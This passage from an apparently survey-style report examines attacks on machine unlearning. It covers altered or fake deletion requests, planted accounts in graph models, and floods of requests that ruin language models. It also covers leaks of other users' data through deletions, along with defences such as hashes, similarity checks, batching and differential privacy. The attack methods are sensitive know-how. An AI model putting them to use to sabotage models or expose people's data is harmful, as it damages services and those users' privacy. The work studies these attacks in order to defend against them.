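The table also has to record which account supplied each file. A matching hash shows that a file was in the training set, but not that the person requesting deletion contributed it. Without the account record, someone could download another contributor's public photograph and have it deleted. The server must then cross off each hash after the deletion. Otherwise a contributor could submit the same 400 genuine photographs ten times, and a server that used gradient ascent would raise the model's error on them each time.

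### Checks that tolerate small differences

A server can accept re-encoded copies by measuring how far an upload is from a stored original and accepting anything within a set distance. Huang and colleagues tested six such measures. Four were perceptual hashes, which, unlike cryptographic hashes, change only a little when the picture changes a little. The simplest, average hashing, typically shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records whether each cell is brighter or darker than the average. The server then counts the cells that differ between two pictures. The other three hashes summarise the differences between neighbouring cells or the picture's broad patterns of light and dark.

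The fifth measure, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, and is designed to match human judgements of similarity. The sixth is the distance between the two images' pixel values. The server needs to store only a short summary of each training image to use perceptual hashes or LPIPS, but it needs the images themselves to compute pixel distance.

The attacker's request contained 100 CIFAR-10 images. To simulate honest users, Huang and colleagues saved the original images as JPEGs at several quality settings. They scored each check by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen malicious image as further from its original than a randomly chosen honest copy. A perfect check scores 1 and chance is 0.5.

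When the attacker could change the images without limit, most of the checks scored above 0.7, and LPIPS was highly effective. But 0.7 is weak for a working service, because in up to three out of ten pairs of one honest and one malicious copy, the honest copy looks more suspicious. If a server used such a check and set its limit low enough to catch most attacks, it would turn away many honest users.

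Huang and colleagues then restricted the attacker to small changes by capping the total distance between each altered image and its original at every step of the search. The attack became slightly less damaging, and most of the checks failed, often with scores well below 0.5. The malicious images were now closer to the originals than the JPEG copies were. LPIPS, which had been highly effective, became the worst of the six checks. Pixel distance also failed, so storing the complete training set does not help a server that only uses it to measure distances.

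A score below 0.5 is still informative, so a server could in principle reverse the check and reject images that are suspiciously close to the original but not identical. But this might also reject an honest contributor's copy saved at very high quality, and an attacker could evade it by adding harmless noise until the images were as far from the originals as a typical JPEG. Distance measures how much an image has changed, while the damage depends on the direction of the change, as in the linear example of Huang and colleagues.

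The result probably extends to the attack of Hu and colleagues, whose pushed images differed from the originals by only about 0.03 on LPIPS, where 0 means identical. Comparing them directly with JPEG copies of the same pictures would show whether it does. The test may also overstate how well the checks work. Real users crop, resize and apply filters, all of which can change a picture more than JPEG compression does, so a service that accepted their copies would have to accept even larger changes from attackers.

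### Unlearning the stored copy

Huang and colleagues propose that the server search its stored training images for the closest match to the upload and unlearn that image instead. The server then doesn't have to judge whether the upload was altered, because the uploaded pixels never enter the calculation. The search would almost always find the right original, whether the upload was a JPEG copy of an airplane image or a version an attacker had deliberately altered, so the attacker's alterations would have no effect.

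Whoever runs the search needs the full training set, so a host without it would have to forward the request to the provider. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the search covers all the stored images, and every upload has a nearest match, even a picture of random noise. An attacker could therefore upload photographs found online and have the server delete similar ones that belong to other people. Restricting the search to the requester's own contributions would prevent this, but the proposal doesn't include that limit, and the provider would need to know who contributed what.

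With that restriction in place, the attacker can still choose which genuine images to withdraw. Huang and colleagues point this out, and their test of random sets of ten genuine images applies to this design. The design also does not protect against condensed images or hidden poison, because the stored copies are exactly what the attacker contributed.

Using record numbers is a simpler way to do the same thing. The provider gives contributors a receipt with these numbers when they supply their data, and contributors quote them to request deletion. They don't need to keep their files, which avoids the problem of re-encoded copies, and they don't have to send sensitive material again.

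However, the server must then look up the record or a log of the training steps that used it, or ask the provider to do so. The host that Hu and colleagues describe has only what users send. Of these designs, only the exact hash lets that host run the deletion itself and still keep altered images out.

### Deleting an account from a graph

In some services, users cannot upload a forget set. *Attack by Unlearning* (March 2026) considers models that learn from graphs, such as a social network in which each account is a node and each friendship is an edge. A deletion request has to name an existing node or edge, and users can delete only the accounts they control. The assumption that the server lacks the training data also fits such services poorly, because the models in these experiments make predictions by combining information from an account's neighbours, so the operator needs the graph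 to run the service.

The attacker can still create fake accounts, wait for the operator to train on them, and then delete them. To design the accounts, the attacker needs a copy of the original graph, which many services expose through public interfaces, but doesn't need access to the operator's model. The attacker trains a substitute model, simulates one step of gradient ascent on it, and adjusts the fake profiles and connections so that unlearning them does the most damage.

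In the tests, the number of fake accounts equalled 5 percent of the number of nodes, and each account had at most five connections. The datasets were three networks of scientific papers (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and one of images from the photo site Flickr. The operator unlearned the accounts with GIF, an approximate method that estimates their influence on the parameters.

| Dataset | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after deletion |
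|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6% | 61.0% |
| Citeseer | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| Pubmed | 83.5% | 24.4% |
| Flickr | 43.2% | 28.6% |

With no fake accounts, accuracy on Pubmed fell by only 1.3 points when the operator deleted ordinary nodes. The Pubmed result after the attack had a standard deviation of almost 14 points between runs, but the loss of accuracy would have been severe even in a good run for the operator.

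Some of the damage comes from the unlearning methods rather than from the attacker's skill. With gradient ascent on Cora, deleting the designed accounts lowered accuracy by 34.7 points, and deleting accounts with random profiles and connections lowered it by 31.3. With CEU, another approximate method, deleting random accounts lowered accuracy by 41 points on Pubmed. In other settings, deleting random accounts had no effect or raised accuracy a little, so the design still matters, and it mattered most with GIF.

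The attackers also designed the fake accounts so that other people's deletions would not trigger the damage early. On Citeseer, deleting an ordinary node left the model at 72.9 percent with this precaution and 65.2 percent without it. An operator who tested a few honest deletions before launch would therefore have seen little damage. The experiments used only approximate unlearning methods, so we don't know how much of the damage would survive retraining. Very little would survive if the fake accounts behave like condensed images.

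### Naming a person instead of sending data

With a language model, the user can name the subject to remove, and the system that Li and colleagues proposed in April 2026 writes the forget set itself. For each subject it explores, the system prompts the model with ten questions and, for real people, keeps any item that appears in at least two of the ten answers. It then prompts the model about those items in connection with the person and keeps the strongest links. The forget set consists of questions that the system writes from chains of linked items, each with the person's name as the answer. The system also writes questions about neighbouring subjects, which some unlearning methods can use to protect knowledge of those subjects.

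This design suits a host with no training data, because the model's own answers replace the missing files. The answers don't have to be correct. When Li and colleagues varied the share of factually correct questions in the forget set from 0 to 100 percent, the results barely changed. But the system can only remove what it manages to draw out of the model, so an honest requester may get an incomplete deletion. In a test with invented authors, it recovered their birthplaces, birth years, genres, awards and books but missed their gender and their parents' jobs.

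This design stops attacks on the wording of the forget set but does not stop the Proxy Unlearning Attack. Li and colleagues found that even an honest request can damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. With negative preference optimisation, the model's score on questions about the named people fell from 0.68 to 0.33, and its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 0.69 to 0.40.

An attacker could also misuse the short description that a user can add to an ambiguous name. The system may use this description when it questions the model, so a misleading one could steer the questions towards someone else. Li and colleagues tested only honest requests, so nobody knows how easily this would work. A name also takes much more work to process than to submit. For a well-known person, the system explored about 88 subjects on average, which at ten questions each is up to 880 questions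 before any unlearning starts.

When a request identifies data by record number, the provider can use the requester's account to establish whether they have any right to the deletion. A request that gives only a name may require the provider to ask for identification, and many people share names. The EDPB suggests a variant that gives the provider more to check, in which a person who believes that a model has memorised their data reports how to reproduce the output. The provider tries this and then considers which unlearning technique to use. It would have to make sure that the prompt doesn't already contain the information, since a model can repeat whatever a user types.

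The table compares the designs on the assumption that the operator also checks who is asking.

| Design | What the user sends | What the operator must keep | Effect on altered copies | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The original file | Hashes and the contributor of each file | Stops them, but also rejects honest re-encoded copies | Data prepared before training, chosen genuine deletions |
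| Similarity check | Any close copy | Perceptual hashes, features or images | Lets small alterations through | The same, plus altered uploads |
| Nearest stored image | Any close copy | The training images | Replaces them with the originals | The same as for exact hashes |
| Record number | A number | The records or a training log | No content to alter | The same as for exact hashes |
| Graph account | The account to delete | The graph | No content to alter | Fake accounts created in order to be deleted |
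| Name | A name and perhaps a description | No training data | No forget set to alter | Names chosen to damage other subjects, misleading descriptions |

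## How much of the data one user can control

A deletion request in any form should cover only data that the user contributed, so the possible harm also depends on how much of the training set one user controls.

Hu and colleagues assume that a malicious user can withdraw at most half of the training images in one class. That limit is 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 each for CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The half is counted after the team set aside a fifth of the training images for validation, which reduced CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images per class to 4,000 and left 400 per class in the other two datasets.

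The limit is meant to represent a user who supplies a small proportion of the data, but it is high. If everyone contributed 2,000 images, a training set of 40,000 would come from 20 people. Even at 400 images each, the size of the smaller request, there would be only 100 contributors.

### From 400 uploads to 2,000

Hu and colleagues repeated their pushing attack with 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 airplane images. With 400 uploads, overall accuracy fell about 6 points more than it did after honest deletions of the same size, and with 2,000 it fell about 12 points more, so five times as many uploads only doubled the damage. One reason is that 400 uploads had already destroyed most of the model's accuracy on airplanes, a class that can account for at most ten points of the overall loss.

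No CIFAR-10 test used fewer than 400 uploads, but in one CIFAR-100 test the attacker uploaded only 40 images of apples, a tenth of the class, to try to make the model mistake apples for sweet peppers. Of the 71 test apples that the model had originally recognised, it still recognised 70 after an honest deletion and 57 after Pushing-I. When the attacker uploaded 200 images, half the class, the model recognised only two.

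Ma and colleagues object that a request to delete 2,000 samples might alert the model's owner. But an honest contributor who had supplied 2,000 photographs and wanted to leave would send a request of the same size, so the alert is useful only if the owner can then check the samples.

### The main attacks on one scale

The table compares attacks by the amount of data they delete. The last column shows how much more accuracy the model lost than it did after an ordinary request of the same size. However, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on retained images instead of new ones, and Jasiorski and colleagues compared their result with a model retrained without the same 25 images.

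| Attack | Samples deleted | Share of a class | Share of the training set | Extra loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, pushing, CIFAR-10 | 400 | 10% of one | 1% | 5.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, pushing, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 50% of one | 5% | 12.3 |
| Hu and colleagues, pushing, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 50% of one | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, condensed images, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.2% of each | 0.2% | 20–32 (76 with log subtraction) |
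| Huang and colleagues, white-box, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Random classes | 0.02% | 91 |
| Huang and colleagues, substitute model, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Random classes | 0.02% | 48 |
| Huang and colleagues, worst of 3,000 genuine sets | 10 | Random classes | 0.02% | 27 |
| Jasiorski and colleagues, genuine images of deer | 25 | 0.7% of one | 0.07% | 11 or 29 |
| Cianfarani and Cohen, adaptive Shapley, retraining | 9,000 | Varies | 36% | 20.5 |

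A large share of a class can be a small share of the data, as with the apples in CIFAR-100.

The amount of data is also a poor guide to the damage. An attacker with white-box access did far more harm with ten images than Hu and colleagues' attacker did with 2,000. In a test that required no special knowledge, Jasiorski and colleagues deleted 25 pictures of deer from a CIFAR-10 model. The model scored 91 percent when retrained without the pictures, but over five runs it averaged 80 percent after unlearning with the influence method and 62 percent with the Fisher method. The Fisher results had a standard deviation of 28 points, so a user who made this request could not predict the damage.

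### Whether the number or the share matters

All these experiments used small datasets, except the ImageNet tests by Huang and colleagues. Whether one person could do similar harm to a much larger model depends on how the server unlearns.

If the server retrains, the share of the data one user controls matters because the remaining data determine the new model. The share also matters for attacks that hide harmful data until a deletion, since the model first has to learn from those data. Di and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 planted 1.2 percent of the training set. In a set of ten million images, the same share would be 120,000 images. ReVeil plants at least 6 percent.

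With gradient ascent, the server takes a step based on the average gradient of the uploaded samples, a formula that does not depend on the size of the training set. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, roughly 25 times as many as CIFAR-10, yet the white-box attack destroyed an ImageNet model with 50 images, or 0.004 percent of the data. Huang and colleagues used a larger step size for ImageNet (0.05) than for CIFAR-10 (0.02).

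An operator could make the step smaller as the dataset grows. Removing one photograph from ten million should change a model less than removing one from 40,000, so a step tuned to imitate retraining should shrink. In the linear example of Huang and colleagues, the number of altered samples an attacker needs grows with the square root of the training set's size. If the same scaling applied here, an attacker who needs 2,000 altered samples against 10,000 retained ones would need 20,000 against a million. That is ten times as many samples, but they equal 2 percent of the retained data instead of 20 percent.

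### Three invented cases

Suppose a million people each contribute ten photographs to a classifier with ten equally large classes, so that each class has a million photographs. To withdraw half of the airplanes, an attacker would need 50,000 people who had contributed only airplanes. One person's ten photographs are 0.001 percent of a class, so withdrawing them would make no noticeable difference under exact retraining. Ten altered photographs might still make a noticeable difference under a badly tuned approximate method.

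One user can control a large share of the data on a rare disease. For example, a skin-disease classifier might be trained on 100,000 images, 40 of which show a rare condition. A patient who supplied 20 of those 40 over years of treatment would control half of the class but only 0.02 percent of the data. Deleting those images could make the model worse for other patients with the condition, even if the request is genuine. The operator might not notice, because a test set with ten images of the condition can measure accuracy on it only in steps of ten percentage points.

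In face recognition, each class may be one person, so a user can own an entire class. If they ask to be forgotten, the model's accuracy on their face should fall to zero. Hu and colleagues define over-unlearning by accuracy on the contributor's own class, so their definition can't be used to detect an attack here. An attack would have to harm other people, for example by making the model stop recognising a colleague. Hu and colleagues' blending attack aimed to do this but mostly failed, and Huang and colleagues' targeted attack requires white-box access.

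### Fake accounts, collusion and data strikes

A limit on each account does little to restrict a person who can open many. In the attack on graph models described earlier, the fake accounts equalled 5 percent of the original nodes. On a social network with ten million accounts, that would be 500,000 fakes, and the operator would have to miss them both when they joined and when they left. A small specialist network would be an easier target because the same percentage would require fewer fakes.

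An attacker doesn't need fake accounts if the server never checks what each user contributed. Huang and colleagues' attack also works when the attacker requests deletion of images that were never in the training set, so limiting the attacker's share of the data would not stop it.

Real users can also collude, as in Ma and colleagues' second scenario. The attacker deletes only 100 condensed images but has to see between 1,000 and 5,000 real ones, or 2 to 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set. In the invented service with a million contributors, 2 percent of the data would come from 20,000 people, far more than a few colluding users. But the number of photographs may matter more than the share, since the attacker only needs enough examples to imitate each class, and a hundred photographs of each class are easy to find.

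Many people might also withdraw their data openly as a protest. Cianfarani and Cohen connect their work to research on "data strikes", in which users withhold data from a technology company to pressure it. Vincent and colleagues simulated such strikes against recommender systems in 2019. Cianfarani and Cohen instead ask how much damage the most harmful choice of deletions could do.

When the server retrains the model, a strike probably needs either very many participants or a narrow focus, since even randomly deleting 36 percent of the images lowered performance by only about five points. A guild of romance authors could have a larger effect on what a model learns about romance novels, because its members hold much of the relevant data. Cianfarani and Cohen note that people could also coordinate deletions to remove harmful behaviour from a model.

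### Many small requests to a language model

A user with little data can also send requests one after another. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who needs only black-box access to a language model. The attacker poses as an ordinary user and sends a rapid stream of deletion requests. Each request forces another update, and the damage builds up until the model is useless.

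Xu and colleagues did not stage this attack. They measured what happens when a model processes up to 300 ordinary requests in sequence. They trained several open models on invented personal details, research papers, code and harmful texts such as rumours, then unlearned part of this material. Their utility score compares each unlearned model with one trained only on the retained texts:

utility = max( 0, 1 − |R / R₀ − 1| )

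Here R combines three measures of how well the unlearned model answers questions about the retained texts, and R₀ is the same quantity for the comparison model. A score of 1 means the two models do equally well. Because R is a geometric mean, it falls to zero if any of the three measures does, so a score of zero can exaggerate the damage. The table therefore also gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. All figures are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

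| Method | Utility after 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 | MMLU after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 58.4% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 61.2% |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 65.6% |

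With gradient ascent, the model was useless on the retained texts after 60 requests, and by the end its MMLU score was no better than chance. A larger model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, stayed useful for longer under the same method. Its utility was 0.68 after 60 requests, 0.27 after 120 and zero after 180.

Since these were ordinary requests, honest users would ruin such a model without an attacker. A company that tested a few dozen deletions in sequence before launch would notice this and choose another method. The attack is more plausible against a method that degrades the model slowly, because a flood of requests could quickly cause damage that the company expected only after years of use.

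Xu and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to overlap between requests. If many deleted texts share common words, each update lowers the probability of those words a little further. Ren and colleagues exploited a similar weakness by adding "please" to the text they asked a model to forget.

FIT, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, therefore filters each request before unlearning it. It divides the text into chunks and compares each with everything deleted earlier. If a chunk closely resembles earlier text, FIT checks how much leaving it out would change the model's loss on the request, and skips it if the change is small. This second check is meant to ensure that FIT still unlearns chunks that look like earlier text but contain different personal details, such as another person's name. FIT also chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method for each request and updates only the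 quarter of the model's layers most relevant to that request.

The filter should stop someone who repeatedly sends the same text, but not someone who sends many unrelated texts. It also mattered less than the choice of unlearning method. Removing the filter lowered utility after 300 requests from 0.71 to 0.63, while removing the choice of method lowered it to 0.07.

### Limits on requests

The easiest protection may be for the server to refuse to unlearn more samples than an account contributed. The model provider could give the server the count for each account without sharing any data. This would prevent someone who had contributed no data from uploading samples to be unlearned, but it would not stop Huang and colleagues' attacker, who needs only ten samples.

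A rate limit slows a burst of requests, but if 60 updates are enough to ruin a model, they will ruin it whether they arrive in an hour or over two months. The delay does give the operator time to test the model between updates and stop applying them. An attacker can easily evade a limit on each account by opening more accounts. If the limit covers the whole service, an attacker can fill the queue and delay honest users' requests.

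There is more evidence for batching, in which the server collects requests and processes them together. Xu and colleagues report that gradient ascent did little harm when a Llama model unlearned its forget set in one operation, but performance declined rapidly within 25 sequential requests. Batching also dilutes the effect of an attacker's samples, but only if the server averages gradients. The overwrite method that Hu and colleagues tested sums the gradients, so 400 altered uploads shift the parameters just as far even when the batch includes other people's deletions.

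Jasiorski and colleagues point out that in a large system, hostile requests will be mixed with honest ones. They suggest that the honest requests could either strengthen an attack or stabilise the model, but they leave the question to future work.

Batching can also harm honest users. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, Bob tries a model before its release, finds nothing about himself and leaves his data in. The company then processes everyone else's deletions together and publishes the final model, which reveals Bob's personal information. If the company had updated the model after each request, Bob might have noticed the leak in time to ask for deletion.

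Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but they require people to hand over more personal data to have some deleted. They also don't stop real users from colluding. A company that collected its training images from the web may have no accounts to check.

European law lets a service refuse excessive requests and gives repetition as an example of excess, so this right applies most clearly to a burst of requests. It would be harder to use against one person who asks once to delete 400 of their own photographs, and harder still against a data strike, in which each participant makes a single ordinary request.

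## Whether exact retraining removes the danger: what deletions reveal about other people

A server that holds all the training data can ignore whatever a user uploads, delete its own copies of the data to be removed and retrain from scratch. This defeats altered requests, but it would still activate poison hidden in the training data, and well-chosen genuine deletions could still lower the model's accuracy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that one person's deletion can also expose the data of people who never requested one, even when the server retrains perfectly. This can happen even though retraining seems to protect privacy by producing a model that could have existed if the user had never taken part.

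### One deletion and a median

Suppose five people give a service their salaries, in thousands: 31, 38, 44, 52 and 60. The service publishes the median, 44. Alice, who earns 60, asks for deletion, and the service correctly recomputes the median from the other four. For an even number of values, Cohen and colleagues take the lower of the middle two, which is 38. Alice now knows someone else's salary, which she could not have learned without deleting her own. Averaging the middle two would not prevent this. The new median would be 41, and because Alice knows that one of the two is 44, she could work out that the other is 38.

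A user who controls more records can learn more. Deleting two values above the median moves the median down one place in the sorted data, so an attacker who had planted 100 high values in a large dataset could read 50 other people's values in order.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the fault in this example may lie with the statistic, since the exact median discloses one person's salary before anyone deletes anything. They therefore look for a task that a service can perform once without exposing anyone, using differential privacy as their standard. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Services usually achieve this by adding random noise.

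### The counting attack

In the main example, the dataset contains whole numbers from 1 to n, with repeats allowed. The service counts the copies of each number and reports how many numbers have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record can change this answer by at most 1, so noise of roughly 1/ε is enough to hide any single record.

The other users' data are a secret set containing half of the numbers, once each. The attacker has contributed 3n copies of every number. Since 3n is a multiple of three, every total leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and the first answer is zero whatever the secret set contains. The attacker then chooses a group of numbers and does the following:

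1. They delete two copies of each number in the group. Their remaining copies leave a remainder of 1, so the total leaves 2 only if the number is also in the secret set.
2. They read the service's new answer, which is roughly how many numbers in the group are in the secret set.
3. They delete one more copy of each number in the group, which makes their own copies a multiple of three again, and choose another group.

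If n is 4 and the secret set is {2, 3}, the attacker starts with 12 copies of each number. Deleting two copies of the number 2 leaves 11, including the secret one. Since 11 has a remainder of 2, the answer rises to 1. Deleting two copies of 4 leaves ten, because 4 isn't in the secret set, and the answer stays at 0. Noise would hide the answers to questions about single numbers, so the attacker asks about large, overlapping groups. Dwork and Yekhanin showed in 2008 that n such answers are enough to reconstruct almost the whole secret set, unless the errors are as large as about √n.

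This version requires 3n² planted records, so with n = 1,000 the attacker plants three million records to expose 500. Cohen and colleagues reduce the number by building the n questions into the task itself. The attacker's records are then blank markers, and the number of markers determines which questions the service must answer. Each time the attacker deletes enough markers, the service must answer the next batch. It can answer any single batch privately, but the batches together reveal the secret set.

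Their theorem states that a service can perform this task once with strong differential privacy, but that an attacker who controls ω(1) records can use deletions to reconstruct almost the entire dataset. Here ω(1) is a number that grows without limit as the dataset grows, however slowly. This version uses an unusually loose δ. For stricter settings, the number has to grow faster than log(1/δ)/ε². With ε = 0.1 and δ at one in a million, that expression is about 1,400, which would still be a tiny share of a very large dataset.

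The proof covers any algorithm that answers accurately after every deletion, whether or not it retrains, so an equally accurate approximate method would leak just as much information.

### From a constructed task to a real algorithm

The theorem concerns a service that counts remainders, which nobody runs, and an attacker who sees a fresh output after every deletion and knows exactly how their own records affect it. It does not show that an image classifier leaks in this way, and Cohen and colleagues did not test one.

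They did test a common algorithm, k-means clustering, in its simplest form. The service sorts points on a line into two clusters and publishes the average of each. Suppose the clusters are {0, 1, 5} and {7, 8, 12}, with averages of 2 and 9, and the attacker owns the 12. When the service deletes it, the right-hand average falls, the boundary between the clusters moves left, and the 5 joins the right-hand cluster. The clusters are now {0, 1} and {5, 7, 8}, and the left-hand average is 0.5. If the attacker knows that the left-hand cluster shrank from three points to two, they can calculate the other person's exact value by subtracting the cluster's new sum from its old one: 3 × 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 5.

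The service does not publish the sizes of the clusters, but the attacker can usually work them out. The attacker can use the averages, the deleted value and a guess at the left cluster's size to calculate how many points changed sides, which must be a whole number. In this example, only a left cluster of three gives a whole number. In simulations with evenly spread data and with two bell-shaped groups, single points changed sides several times as the attacker deleted their own records. The attack may be harder in real clustering, which often uses many dimensions and more clusters.

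### Protecting the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose calling an algorithm "undeleted-safe" if someone who has only its first output and the deleted values could simulate all its later outputs. An exact sum passes because anyone who knows that the five salaries total 225 and that Alice's 60 was deleted can calculate the new total of 165. The median fails because nobody could calculate the new median of 38 from the old median of 44 and Alice's 60.

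The definition deliberately does not cover what the first output reveals, nor does it protect Alice, whose salary anyone can find by comparing the two totals. Cohen and colleagues argue that Alice can weigh this risk before she asks for deletion, whereas the people who stay have no say in her decision.

Most earlier definitions treat retraining as the ideal, so a service that retrains satisfies them but is still open to the attack. Others forbid too much, including exact sums. In 2020, Garg and colleagues required that, after Alice's deletion, everything other people have seen should look as if she had never contributed. An exact sum fails this requirement because people have already seen a total that included her. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) required only that nobody could tell which of two records she had deleted,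 but the size of the fall in the total reveals which one it was.

Chourasia and Shah's definition in *Forget Unlearning* (2022) considers each output after a deletion separately. Cohen and colleagues show that this definition also rules out exact sums, and that any definition that considers outputs separately can miss a leak. For example, a service might publish a random string of bits and, after Alice's deletion, publish the same string with the bits flipped wherever her data has a 1. Each string is random on its own, but comparing the two reveals her data.

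A service that publishes sums can protect the people who stay while adding little error. It adds noise to the first total and then subtracts each deleted value exactly. If the noisy total is 228 instead of 225, the error remains 3 however many people leave. To protect the people who leave as well, the service has to accept an error that grows with the number of deletions, but only logarithmically. The first approach works for any method that the service can compute from a short, fixed list of sums. Deep network training can't be computed this way, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

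A server that publishes its parameters and runs plain gradient ascent on only the uploaded samples would also be undeleted-safe, because anyone with the old parameters and the deleted samples could calculate the new parameters. Such a server is exposed to altered uploads, whereas a server that retrains uses everyone else's data again for every new model.

Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, require that a service's answers be distributed as if the deleted data had never existed, and that the whole sequence of answers be differentially private. For sums, histograms and k-means, they prove that a service can meet both conditions with about the same error as it would need for privacy alone. For k-means, they show that an algorithm by Dupré la Tour, Henzinger and Saulpic already meets both. It works from noisy counts in fixed regions,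 which hide the movement of a single point. For counting distinct values, however, any algorithm that meets both conditions must have a large error, even on the easiest data.

### What trained classifiers reveal

The evidence on classifiers is experimental, and much of it concerns the person whose data was deleted. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran et al., 2024) compared linear regression models before and after a deletion and reconstructed the deleted record almost perfectly. Attackers can recover less from deep networks. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang et al., 2024) studied what an ordinary user could learn from black-box access to the models before and after deletion.

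The user starts with random noise and adjusts it, query by query, until the old model assigns it to a chosen class with more than 99.9 percent confidence. They make ten such images for each class and submit them again after the deletion. The class whose images lose the most confidence is probably the class of the deleted data. The table shows how often this guess was right for ten classes of STL-10 pictures, with about 50 training images per class in the final training stage. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

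| Share of the class deleted | Approximate unlearning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Retraining helped most when few images were deleted, because its randomness also changes the model's confidence in other classes. Requesters already know the class of their own data, so an attack that infers it threatens people whose deletions someone else is watching. A server with the parameters from before and after the deletion could also recover recognisable pictures if the update was approximate. This mostly failed after retraining unless the training set was tiny.

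For the people who stay, the documented risk is membership inference, for example by someone who has a patient's photograph and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, make the requester the attacker. They delete 5 percent of the training data, wait for the server to retrain, and calculate

Δ = p_new(y) − p_old(y)

where p(y) is the probability that a model gives to the record's correct label. The models have largely memorised the retained images, so their confidence in those barely changes. It moves more on images that neither model has seen.

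On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, this comparison told members from non-members with 93.9 percent accuracy, against 84.2 percent from the old model alone and 85.8 percent from the new one. But the classifier's accuracy on new images fell from 81 to 67 percent after retraining without just 5 percent of the data, which suggests the retraining went badly and exaggerated the changes. The results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, are more convincing because the classifier lost less than one point of accuracy. The comparison was 82.1 percent accurate there, against about 70 percent from either model alone. Some of the gain might also come from having any two separately trained models to compare, which a company could expose by retraining for other reasons.

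*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* assumes an attacker who does not choose what the server deletes, and who tries to sort records into those that were deleted, those that remain and those that were never there. On CIFAR-10, an attack on the old model alone recognised 80.3 percent of the retained images as members. The same attack on the retrained model recognised 92.9 percent, and using both models raised this to 96.1 percent. These figures count only images that remained, so an attacker who always guessed "remains" would score 100 percent. Accuracy across all three groups is a fairer test. It was 80 percent on CIFAR-100 and 59 percent on CINIC-10, a larger ten-class dataset, while guessing would give 33 percent.

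The attack depends heavily on overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. When both models had a small gap, the attacker sorted only 37.5 percent of CIFAR-10 records correctly, little better than chance. A well-trained model may therefore reveal much less about whose data remained than these experiments suggest.

### When the server overwrites the old model

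Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* that attackers can rarely compare the models from before and after a deletion, because a server normally replaces the old model as soon as it has unlearned the data. Replacing the model stops someone who arrives after the deletion, but a requester knows the deletion is coming and can query the old model beforehand and save its answers.

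Zheng and colleagues can infer which class the server removed even when they have only the new model. They generate inputs that the model assigns to each class and look for a class where the model's probabilities are abnormal. The method applies when a deletion removes an entire class, as it might in a face recognition system where each person is a class.

| Attack | Old model | New model | Other knowledge | What the attacker learns |
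|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, counting | First output | Output after every deletion | Own records, exact task | Almost all the undeleted data |
| Hu and colleagues (2024), user | Black-box | Black-box | None | Class of the deleted data |
| Hu and colleagues (2024), server | Parameters | Parameters | None | Deleted images |
| Xue and colleagues | Black-box | Black-box | Similar data, model design, training and unlearning procedures | Whether a known record remains |
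| *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* | Black-box | Black-box | Similar data | Whether a known record remains, has gone or was never there |
| Zheng and colleagues, black-box version | None | Black-box | None | Which whole class has gone |

### Requests that depend on earlier answers

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) proves that SISA's guarantee of exact unlearning can fail if people choose their deletions after seeing the model's answers.

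In their example, the training set contains two copies of every record, and the server splits it at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for a record it has seen and "don't know" for any other. The majority vote is right only when the two copies are in different shards, which happens two thirds of the time. With 300 pairs, the service answers correctly for about 200. An adaptive requester deletes those 200 pairs. In each of the remaining 100 pairs, both copies are in the same shard, so the service now gets every one wrong. A server that reshuffled the data and retrained from scratch would get about 67 right. The difference comes from the old partition, whose influence exact unlearning should have removed.

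Gupta and colleagues also tested SISA with neural networks on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. The models for those shards became less accurate than the others far more often than chance would explain. The test requires a requester who can see every shard's model and delete anyone's images, which no single contributor can do. But honest requests can also depend on a model's answers. For instance, researchers might publish an attack that identifies certain people, who then ask for deletion.

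Differential privacy can restore the guarantee. Here the noise has to hide the server's random choices, such as the partition, and not the training records. The server adds noise to the vote, and each prediction uses up part of a privacy budget. When the budget runs out, the server has to reshuffle and retrain everything. The number of predictions it can give before then is

ε² / ( 8 · ε′² · ln(1/δ) )

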